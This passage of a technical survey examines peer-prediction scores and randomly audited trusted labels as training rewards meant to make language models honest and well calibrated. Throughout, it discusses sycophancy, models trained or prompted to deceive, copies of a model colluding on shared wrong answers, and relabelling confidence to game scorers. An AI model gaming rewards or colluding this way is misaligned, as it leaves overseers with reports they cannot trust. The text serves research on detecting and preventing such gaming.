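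Suppose 60% of reviewers answer "true" to the claim that the botanist studied in Leipzig, and every reviewer forecasts that 80% will. Then "true" scores ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.29 and "false" scores ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. With α = 1, everyone also loses 0.10 for the inaccurate forecast, so the totals are -0.39 for "true" and 0.59 for "false". The whole group's scores always add up to zero at this value of α.

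### Why an honest answer should beat its forecast

A respondent's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. In the earlier example, where each reviewer's evidence is right 80% of the time, a reviewer with evidence for a claim expects 78% of the others to say "true", and a reviewer with evidence against it expects 62%. Each expects the group's average forecast to underestimate how many people will give their own answer, because the average includes forecasts from people with the opposite evidence.

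Under output agreement, the reviewer with evidence against the Leipzig claim did better by hiding it. Under the serum, in a large group of honest reviewers, that reviewer does better by reporting it. The information score for answering "true" is 0.07 if the claim is true and -1.17 if it is false. For answering "false", it is -0.19 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The reviewer still thinks the claim is true with probability 0.69, but expects a score of -0.31 for "true" and 0.13 for "false". The designer can assign these scores without knowing how often claims are true or how accurate the reviewers are.

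### Surprisingly popular answers

The same comparison can pick out the right answer when most people are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more common than people had predicted, which made it the surprisingly popular answer.

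Stated confidence cannot replace respondents' forecasts of how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical questions that have different correct answers but would draw the same votes and the same stated confidence from ideal respondents.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
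| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" voters' forecast of "yes" | 86% | 50% |
| "No" voters' forecast of "yes" | 71% | 25% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

On 490 real questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which the researchers also collected confidence, it produced 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn a majority.

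*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applied a related idea to the answers of a single model. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by up to 24 percentage points.

### The theorem's premises and samples from a model

Prelec proved that honest answers and forecasts form an equilibrium if respondents share a prior, the group is large, people who give the same answer hold the same beliefs about the others, and the others are honest. All of these conditions apply differently when the respondents are samples from a language model.

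*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that samples from one model share a prior almost automatically, because they come from the same weights and prompt. There is still uncertainty about what the other samples will be, since the model cannot calculate within a single response how often it would give each answer. But the "evidence" behind each response is then little more than the result of random sampling. It reveals what the model tends to say about the botanist, which may not be true. Different models could provide more varied evidence, but they are not guaranteed to share a prior.

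Large groups are easy to produce by sampling. However, the size the theorem requires depends on the prior, which the designer does not know.

The condition on beliefs is harder to satisfy. One sample may reject the Leipzig claim because it recalls a degree from another university, and another because the question sounds like a trick. The two would give the same answer but make different forecasts. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge this concern, since honesty's advantage shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons.

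A designer cannot assume at the start that the other respondents are honest, because training is supposed to produce that honesty. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* adds that models are not strategic agents and share much of their training data. When four models judged 871 code-review items, every version of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, although calibration error fell. The experiment used the serum to combine answers, so it does not show how a model would respond to training on the score.

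### A version for small groups

The original serum can reward lying in a small group. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents, two of them honest. If the third has evidence for "high", answering "high" earns -0.45 on average and answering "low" earns 0.30. In a very large group with the same prior, "high" earns 0.19 and "low" earns -0.24.

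Their robust version works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two answers. To score one respondent, it takes a second respondent's forecast w of the share who will say "true". It then moves this forecast up by δ if the first respondent says "true" and down by δ if the answer is "false", where δ is the smaller of w and 1 - w. The result is a shadow forecast, w'. If a third respondent's answer is v (1 for "true", 0 for "false") and the first respondent's own forecast is u, the score is

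[1 - (w' - v)²] + [1 - (u - v)²]

Each part is a Brier reward plus 1, so the total score is always between 0 and 2. The original score has no lower limit if someone forecasts 0 or 1.

Suppose the first reviewer has evidence against the Leipzig claim and the second has evidence for it. The second forecasts 0.78, so the shadow forecast is 1 if the first says "true" and 0.57 if the first says "false". The two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the third reviewer will say "true" with probability 0.74. That is closer to 0.57 than to 1, so "false" earns the higher Brier reward. If the second reviewer also has evidence against the claim, "false" again gives the closer forecast. The logarithmic score does not always give the closer forecast a higher reward, so this proof relies on the Brier score.

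Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone saying "true" and forecasting that 100% of the others will too, which earns everyone the maximum score of 2 whatever the evidence. Witkowski and Parkes suggest keeping the total payment constant by leaving one randomly chosen respondent out of the scoring and giving that respondent whatever remains of the budget. No other equilibrium then pays the group more than honesty.

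### When the answer is a confidence level

A designer could elicit confidence by asking respondents to choose one of eleven levels from 0% to 100% and to forecast how many others will choose each one. The serum would then reward respondents for choosing a level that turned out to be more common than forecast, but its formula would not connect 80% with being right 80% of the time.

Suppose a model's samples all report 0.9 when their information supports 0.7, and 0.7 when it supports 0.9. If the forecasts allow for this swap, the samples score the same as honest ones, because the levels carry the same information under different names. Two possible answers can be relabelled only by reversing them, but eleven confidence levels can be relabelled in almost 40 million ways. Consistent overconfidence doesn't lower the score either, as long as different beliefs still lead to different numbers.

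Sixty-four samples across eleven levels average about six per level, so the actual shares are noisy. Each respondent also has to make a much longer forecast, and the robust version does not apply. Goel, Reeves and Pennock developed another method, collective revelation, for numerical estimates such as how common a disease is. It also does not require a known true answer, and it adjusts for some experts being better informed than others.

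A designer could instead keep the true-or-false question and score confidence against the surprisingly popular answer. That answer would then act as a checker label, so the best report would again be the acceptance probability a, and the label's errors would distort it.

### The serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and paired each with a user's opinion. For example, they paired the question of whether Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar with a claim by someone from Yangon that Yangon is the capital. The 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B produced 64 responses to each of 800 training questions, and these responses served as the respondents. Each response contained an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people on Earth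 who would say "true", but the reward compared this forecast with the answers in the 64 responses rather than with people's answers.

Their theory assumes that each response starts with an honest answer, drawn at random according to the model's belief, and replaces it with the user's view with some fixed probability. It also assumes a common prior that rules out no answer, and that different honest answers lead to different beliefs about the group. With α = 1, they prove three results:

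- The best forecast is the response's honest expectation of how the others will answer, whatever answer it gives itself. This holds for groups of any size, including partly sycophantic ones.
- In a large enough group, an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one. In a partly sycophantic group, this requires forecasts that already allow for the sycophancy.
- In the limit of a very large group, no shared rule for answering has a higher information score than honesty, though reversing every answer scores the same.

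The second result is an average over questions. Suppose the forecasts are always close to 50%, and 90% of the model's honest answers agree with the user. Following the user then has an information score of 0.59, and honesty has a score of 0.37. If only 10% agree with the user, following the user scores -1.61 and honesty still scores 0.37. Mytsyk and colleagues do not prove that training on these rewards makes a model less sycophantic.

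In the experiment, which used 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell from 97% to 95%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table compares these results with those of other rewards and methods, in percentage points.

| Training method | Uses correct labels | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy with the opinion |
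|---|---|---|---|
| Full serum | no | -19 | +13 |
| Information score only | no | +24 | -29 |
| Prediction score only | no | -14 | +11 |
| Robust serum | no | +11 | -13 |
| Robust serum, fixed total payment | no | 0 | -5 |
| Peer Truth Serum | no | -15 | +14 |
| Reward for correctness | yes | -18 | +17 |
| Synthetic data | yes | -23 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | yes | -21 | +19 |
| SMART | yes | -6 | 0 |

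The last three methods come from earlier research. The synthetic data consist of examples in which the user's opinion does not determine the right answer. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the parts of the network most responsible for sycophancy, and SMART trains on reasoning paths found by search. Without using labels, the serum did about as well as the first two, but its training used roughly 80 times as much computation. Pinpoint tuning did not generalize to a differently worded prompt.

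Peer Truth Serum doesn't require a forecast. It rewards a response for matching another response, and the reward is larger if the answer has been rare in the past. Because both this method and the original serum give larger rewards for rarer answers, Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this feature reduces sycophancy. The robust versions lack it, but their rewards are also noisier, which could also explain why they failed.

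The prediction score alone produced most of the improvement, which is harder to fit with the theory because this score does not depend on the answer. One possible reason is that the prompt told the model it would be rewarded for surprisingly common answers. Another is that responses with the majority answer also made better forecasts. Strengthening the majority would usually have helped, because the model was already right on 80% of the questions with an opinion.

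The effect was weaker on other models. Among the four other models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and only under the prompt used for training. When the user objected repeatedly, all five models held their position for longer, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers did not measure whether the forecasts became accurate, and they did not train the models to state confidence in their answers.

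### Ways to gain without honesty

If all samples give the same answer and forecast 100% agreement, they all score zero. This is an uninformative equilibrium like those of other peer methods. A model that reaches this state stays there because equal rewards give the training algorithm nothing to reinforce. Training on the information score alone made the model collapse this way: it gave one answer to every question and got about half of them right. Phi-3 also collapsed under the full score, and the researchers used the correct answers to select an earlier version.

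The score can reward movement toward such a state while forecasts lag behind the answers. In one training group, the question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claimed that it was Erdenet. Three responses reasoned that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and then answered "false". They forecast that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true". If 63 of 64 responses followed this pattern and one honestly answered "true", the wrong answer would have an information score of about 2.2 and the honest one about -3.9. Sycophancy rose temporarily in four of the five runs that used some version of the serum's score, as the theory predicts, though chance could also explain this.

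A respondent can also make an answer look surprising by forecasting that few others will give it. Prelec and colleagues warn that people could manipulate a surprisingly popular vote this way. In Mytsyk and colleagues' version of the serum, each respondent's forecast counts towards the group's average, so respondents raise their information scores by giving low forecasts for their own answers. At α = 1, the loss on the prediction score exactly cancels this incentive. At α = 0.5, a respondent who expects 70% of the others to agree does best by forecasting 40% in a group of three, but 69.5% in a group of 64. Without a prediction score, the best forecast for one's own answer is zero.

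A shared misconception can earn a reward even without manipulation. Suppose 95% of a model's samples accept the misprinted claim "born in 1812", but on average they forecast only 60% agreement. The false answer gets an information score of 0.46, and rejecting the claim gets -2.08. Training the model to forecast accurately can remove this bonus, but if every sample correctly forecasts 95%, both answers have an information score of zero and the reward still does not favour the true one.

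Using several models may not help much, because they share mistakes, as Kohli's panel of judges did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling models, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. If the models also underestimate how widely they share a mistake, the serum gives that mistake the highest score.

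## Peer methods tested on language models

In the truth-serum study from the previous section, models predicted one another's answers. Other researchers have used a separate model to make the predictions, or calculated the score from a table of verdicts.

### Predicting one answer from another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, called the expert, to make the forecasts. Several participants answer the same question. The expert estimates how likely participant t was to write its answer, once from the question alone and once after reading the answer of participant s. Participant s then earns

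ln P(answer of t, given the answer of s) - ln P(answer of t)

added up over the other participants and, if there are several, the experts. An answer earns a positive reward if it makes other answers easier to predict. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the two are related.

Under this score, the reviewer with evidence against the Leipzig claim does better by saying "false". An accurate expert expects the second reviewer to say "true" with probability 0.74, or 0.62 after reading that the first said "false". Saying "false" therefore scores 0.04 on average, and saying "true" scores -0.04. Honesty is an equilibrium if everyone shares a prior, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score.

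To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 domains. They ranked the answers using scores from the expert, SmolLM-135M, which was about a sixtieth of the copies' size. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on rankings from a model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

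The result is good evidence that the scores carry information about truth. It is weaker evidence about a strategic learner, because the model trained on answers the expert had already ranked, so it could not test new ones against the score. Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were also honest.

### Why a weaker expert might do better

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues compared how well peer scores and model judges could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer scores still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the size gap grew.

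The proposed reason is that a strong expert can predict an answer from the question alone, so another participant's answer barely changes its forecast, whether or not that answer is honest. A weak expert has to rely on the other participant's answer, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage.

No model was trained against the peer score in these comparisons. Most of the deceptive answers came from prompts that asked for convincing falsehoods. One test used MisleadLM, which had learned from training on human feedback to mislead people, and found the same trend.

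The size gap between the expert and the participants only partly explains the results. With 7-billion-parameter participants, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest answer the higher score on 80% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%. But a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% with much smaller participants.

Spotting deception is also easier than spotting mistakes. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

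| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | -0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | -0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | -0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong mark tend to be low. That does not explain the negative correlations, which mean that correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones.

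The correlation between average peer score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge, the category closest to the claims in a biography.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply peer scores to verdicts. One model answers multiple-choice questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, say whether each answer is correct. For each pair of these judges, a program counts the questions on which both say "correct" (A), both say "incorrect" (D), or they disagree in one direction or the other (B and C). It then calculates

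AD - BC

The reward is this number multiplied by the same quantity from a separate set of questions. For honest reviewers of a hundred claims in the running example, this number is 58 × 10 - 16 × 16 = 324 on average. A judge that always says "correct" gets a reward of zero.

Ten rounds of updates then shift each judge's probability of saying "correct" towards the verdicts that earn more, without changing the models' weights. The majority verdict was 87.0% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On the broader MMLU test, it was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.0%. On the very hard GPQA questions, it was 22.5% accurate, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

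Much of the improvement came from weak judges catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest judge rose from 57% to 86% and the strongest from 83% to 85%.

The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that the judges run separately, but separate models can still make the same mistake. Two of the three judges derive from Qwen models, and one of those two also writes the answers.

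The updates can make individual verdicts worse. In one published example, the answering model attributed the cracks in the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, to tectonic movements. Two of the three judges correctly rejected this answer before the updates, but all three accepted it afterwards. The number of correct majority verdicts across the example's eight questions still rose from five to six.

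### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a peer score to control how much a model learns from each answer. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer a mathematics question in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. An earlier answer's score, r, is the increase in the log probability that its own author gives to the reference after reading that answer. The model then trains on its own answer with weight

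1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

An answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27 and one with r = -3 gets 0.73. The aim is to change a model less when it already agrees with the group. But as written, the formula makes a model imitate its own answers, most strongly the ones that predict the group's answer worst. That seems unlikely to move the model towards the group.

Accuracy still rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on harder competition problems and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Ordinary training on majority answers worked less well. On simultaneous equations, for example, the peer weights raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 21.4% to 25.5%, while training on majority answers lowered it to 20.2%.

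Some of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Gemma-2-2B, for example, improved by 0.9 points on the word problems, where its results varied by about 3 points. The models also trained on the questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. The gains levelled off within five passes.

### What the tests reveal about confidence

The experiments put different amounts of pressure on the peer score.

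| Test | Use of the peer score | Source of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, recovery of accuracy | Ranks a fixed set of answers for training | Earlier training on deceptive answers |
| Qiu and colleagues, comparison with judges | Measures answers, with no training | Mostly prompts to deceive |
| Chen and colleagues | Shifts the probabilities of verdicts | Ordinary mistakes |
| Feng and colleagues | Sets the size of each training step | Ordinary mistakes |
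| Truth-serum study | Serves as the reward throughout training | Mostly sycophancy |

Only the truth-serum study updated a model's weights over repeated rounds to raise the score. None of these experiments rewarded a stated probability, so they are at best indirect evidence about confidence.

Qiu and colleagues' method would not by itself make an added confidence report honest. Their score covers the whole response, typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, so a number at the end would have little effect on the score unless it helped the expert. If the expert took the number as the chance that another participant agrees, a model would score best by reporting that chance rather than the probability that its answer is true. If the expert learned each number's meaning from examples, a model could relabel its confidence levels without losing reward, as it could under the truth serum.

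The judges' probabilities in Peer Elicitation Games are a poor substitute for honest confidence. Each update makes the verdict with the higher reward more likely, so repeated updates tend to push the probability towards 0 or 1 even when the evidence is mixed.

### How shared errors earn a reward

A peer score depends only on what respondents report, so it can detect that their reports have something in common but not whether the common cause is the truth. Copies of one model share its mistakes, and models trained on similar data share many of theirs. A peer score can therefore reward a shared mistake as if it were correct.

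Suppose the participants have all learned the botanist's birth year from the misprinted encyclopedia. Before reading any answer, the expert gives "1812" a probability of 5%. After one participant writes "1812", the expert gives a 90% probability that the next will too. The first participant earns ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.89. If the first participant instead honestly writes "1821" and the expert's forecast of "1812" drops to 2%, that participant earns -0.92.

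Such agreement on errors is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested gave a wrong answer to 160 questions with ten options each. On one of these questions, they all chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of them did.

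Qiu and colleagues tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and small experts still did well. This counts against the suspicion that the score merely measures resemblance to an honest majority. But the deceptive models were instructed to give false answers, so the test does not cover mistakes that honest models share.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured such mistakes with 15 models and five datasets. If two models accept false claims at rates e1 and e2, and their errors have correlation φ, they both accept a false claim with probability

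e1e2 + φ × √[e1(1 - e1)e2(1 - e2)]

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time when their errors are independent, about 10% when the correlation φ is 0.36, and about 8% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both were wrong. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, same-family pairs accepted 8.4% and mixed pairs 8.9%.

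A developer can find some shared errors without labels by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. If two models each agree both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share an error. For written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors after a correction for a tendency to say yes. It misses errors where both models consistently accept the falsehood and reject the truth, as they would if they had learned the same misprint.

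**A weak, independent expert.** Qiu and colleagues' results give some support to using an expert that is separate from the participants and much smaller. However, the expert is rewarded only for predicting the other answer, not for judging whether it is true. An expert that already had information about the misprint might assign "1812" a probability of 80% beforehand and 95% afterwards, and so give a reward of only ln(0.95/0.8) = 0.17. The expert without that information gave 2.89. A weaker expert gives a larger reward for anything the participants share, including their mistakes.

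Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when participants and experts have different priors, provided that there are enough of both and that all their priors come from the same population. Their scores became more accurate at detecting prompted deception as the number of participants grew. But if most models in the population have learned the misprint, most new participants will have learned it too. Kohli's panel of judges had the same limitation.

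### Collusion between copies

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a participant who deceives alone. The researchers varied the number of deceptive copies among four Llama participants to see what happens when several deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. With this smaller expert, a copy that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same generally raised its score.

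The copies were prompted to give convincing falsehoods, but not to agree on one. Training could produce closer coordination without any communication, because an update to shared weights changes every copy at once. Equilibrium proofs don't cover this case, since they apply to one participant changing strategy at a time.

Suppose all copies learn the earlier example's rule and say "false" only about the one claim in five that contains an exact date. An expert that worked out this rule from the claims would predict every verdict and award the copies zero. An expert that missed the rule, but had learned that the copies always agree, would award them an average of 0.50 per claim. Honest reviewers in the running example score only 0.01. A weak expert is more likely to miss the rule.

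### Training on majority answers

The clearest evidence of what happens when a model trains on its own agreement comes from training on math problems. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches the label earns a point. This is output agreement, the method that peer prediction was meant to improve on, with samples from one model as the respondents.

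In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. At first it did as well as a model trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of rewards that matched the truth fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

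The rewards start out more accurate than the labels. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of majority answers and 92% of rewards were correct at the start of training. When the majority is wrong, most of the other attempts are usually wrong in different ways, so they rightly earn nothing. As training concentrates the attempts on the majority answer, more of them earn a point for the same mistake.

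He and colleagues prove that, if the majority answer stays the same, its share of the attempts approaches 100%. If each round of training reached its optimum, a share m would become

m × e^(1/β) / (m × e^(1/β) + 1 - m)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, a share of 40% grows to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. This also destroys a common measure of confidence, the share of a model's attempts that give the same answer, because it approaches 100% whether the answer is right or wrong.

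The training algorithm can speed up the process. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation penalizes dissenting attempts more heavily as agreement grows. When 90% of attempts agree, each dissenting attempt gets an adjusted reward of -3. When 99% agree, each gets about -10, even if it is the only correct attempt.

In extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that push all answers in the same direction, for example towards a particular number, and receive a training signal from every problem. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer to each, so the shared push has more time to grow. In a small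 model, removing this shared direction prevented the collapse.

Peer scores that subtract agreement on unrelated questions would remove the reward for giving one answer to everything, but they would still reward a model for settling on a different wrong answer to each question. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse mainly to wrong majority answers like these. Training stabilized when the researchers excluded the incorrect majority labels, but they needed the true answers to identify those labels.

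## Auditing a random sample with trusted labels

Checker labels alone cannot show which accepted claims are false, no matter how many labels a developer collects. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for models trained on a checker's rewards. They assume the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record contains every prompt, answer, label and model update, but no other information about correctness.

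Suppose the checker accepts both "born in 1812" and "born in 1821" for the botanist. The labels are the same whichever year is right, so training has the same effect on the model. Any method that uses only the record gives the same verdict on "born in 1812" in both cases, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. A method that guesses at random is still wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

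Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network trained on simulated answers. At the start, 30% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. The acceptance rate rose during training, while accuracy eventually fell. The researchers then counted the right answers as wrong and the wrong ones as right. Under this reversed definition, accuracy rose, yet the training record was identical.

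The proof shows that no method is guaranteed to succeed, but a method can still succeed if outside knowledge excludes one of the possibilities. Peer scores and error rates estimated from three checkers rely on such knowledge when they assume that errors are independent, while a trusted label supplies it directly.

### The audited score

The developer pays the ordinary score S(q, z) on every claim. With probability r, the developer also audits the claim, obtains the truth y and adds

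[S(q, y) - S(q, z)] / r

The average payment is then

S(q, z) + r × [S(q, y) - S(q, z)] / r = S(q, y)

This is the score the report would have earned with a perfect checker, so the model's best report is p. The formula contains no error rates, and the result holds even if the checker's errors depend on the claim.

With random audits, an honest report of 0.03 on the misprinted birth year earns a higher average reward than a report of 1, whereas the correction based on average error rates favored the report of 1. Suppose the developer audits 5% of claims and uses the Brier score. A report of 1 on "born in 1812" earns 0 without an audit and -20 with one, which averages -1. A report of 0.03 earns -0.94 without an audit and 17.86 with one, which averages about -0.001.

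The same method works for the RLCR reward, which adds a point for correctness. An honest report of confidence p then earns p² on average, so the model earns the most by making the claim most likely to be true, even if the checker would rate another claim higher.

The audit probability may vary from claim to claim, and may even depend on the checker's label or the stated confidence, as long as it is never zero and the developer divides by the probability actually used. If reviewers never audit claims that require a visit to an archive, the model's best report on those claims is still the acceptance probability a. The model must also be unable to tell which individual claims the developer will audit. Otherwise it can report p on those and a on the rest.

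### The cost of rare audits

Suppose the model reports 0.9 on a false claim that the checker accepts. Without an audit, the Brier reward is -0.01. With r = 0.05, an audit adds

(-0.81 + 0.01) / 0.05 = -16

The average is -0.81, as it should be, but 19 times out of 20 the model loses almost nothing. A training program that limits extreme rewards would make the correction too small. With a floor of -5, for example, the average loss would be only 0.26. Dividing by a group's standard deviation also distorts the score, because it shrinks large corrections the most.

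A better checker makes the payments less noisy because fewer audits lead to a correction. If the checker mislabels a share e of the claims that the model believes with probability p, the label in the Brier reward has an effective variance of

p(1 - p) + e(1 - r)/r

The first term is the variance with perfect labels. Statisticians use the same idea in prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average from many easily obtained predictions and then uses a small labelled sample to remove the predictions' average error.

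The table shows how many trusted labels are needed with each checker when r = 0.05. As in an earlier test, the model's belief is 0.7, and the advantage of reporting 0.7 over 0.9 has to reach twice its standard error. Scoring only audited claims and ignoring the checker would take 84 trusted labels. In the last column, the developer replaces each verdict with the probability that a claim with that verdict is true.

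| Checker | Wrong verdicts | Trusted labels needed with raw verdicts | Trusted labels needed with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example checker | 13% | 54 | 46 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 28% | 110 | 60 |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 21% | 86 | 64 |
| GPT-4-turbo, answers to experts' questions | 37% | 143 | 81 |

Raw verdicts reduce the number of trusted labels needed only if the checker is wrong on less than p(1 - p) of the claims, which is 21% here. Well-calibrated probabilities never increase that number, but they barely reduce it if the checker is weak. The example checker's 54 labels are also spread over about 1,070 claims, so the developer saves expert time but has to do more training.

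### How many labels a checker needs

The developer also needs trusted labels to calibrate a checker's verdicts, which can come from earlier audits. A claim's own audit must not influence the probability used for that claim, or the average reward will no longer equal S(q, y).

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) studied panels of 38 to 174 model judges that pick the better of two answers. Li combined their votes and fitted a three-parameter formula that converts the result into a probability. On one benchmark, a panel of 104 judges reached an average logarithmic penalty of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300 to do the same. In theory, weak judges can help. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the labels can be used to learn that its votes should count in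 reverse.

However, the measured penalties are suspiciously low. On the JudgeBench benchmark, a majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs, and calibration reduced its penalty from 0.568 to 0.023. A penalty of 0.023 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Rescaling a vote that is wrong on three pairs in ten would not normally achieve this. It could happen if the data coded the better answer the same way on nearly every pair, because the formula could then predict that code regardless of the judges' votes. The figure of 75 is therefore weak evidence of how many labels a fact-checker would need.

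Li also cites a paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", on when model judges can reduce the need for human labels. The savings in the table are similarly modest. At best, the number of labels falls from 84 to 46.

### Trusted labels during training

Moya and colleagues tested audits on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits using a given rule, but the checker's score depended only on the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint whose last pair was right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

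Ordinary training raised the checker's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% but lowered true accuracy from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, which took about 72 trusted labels per run, and trained the model against the errors they found, giving each error four times its normal weight. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

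This was a favourable case, because the audits were always right and the model had one very common way to cheat. If a particular kind of false claim appears once in a thousand claims and the developer audits 5% of claims, the audits will catch one per 20,000 claims on average. The experiment also audited only accepted answers, because its checker never rejected a correct one, but a confidence reward requires audits of rejected claims too.

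Trusted labels help much less if they replace some of the checker's labels but get no extra weight. *When Self-Belief Misleads* describes math training with true answers for 20% of the problems and the model's own majority answers for some or all of the rest. The table gives the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tests.

| Labels used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
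| True answers for every problem | 44.6 |
| Majority answers only | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 35.5 |
| True answers for a chosen 20% | 43.6 |

When a random 20% of the problems had true answers, training still collapsed, because wrong majority answers kept earning rewards on the other problems. In the last row, a small classifier estimated which majority answers were reliable. The researchers kept those, obtained true answers for the problems where a wrong label would distort training most, and discarded the rest. Discarding may explain part of the gain, since models trained only on the random 20% did better than models that also used majority answers for the remainder.

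A developer can similarly audit confidence reports on doubtful claims with a higher probability. The other claims still need some chance of an audit, and the developer has to divide each correction by that claim's audit probability.

When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at some training steps, accuracy recovered even though the models usually kept their trigger phrases. The faulty checker ended up accepting nearly every answer, so nearly all answers got the same reward from it, and only the steps with the perfect checker still guided the model.

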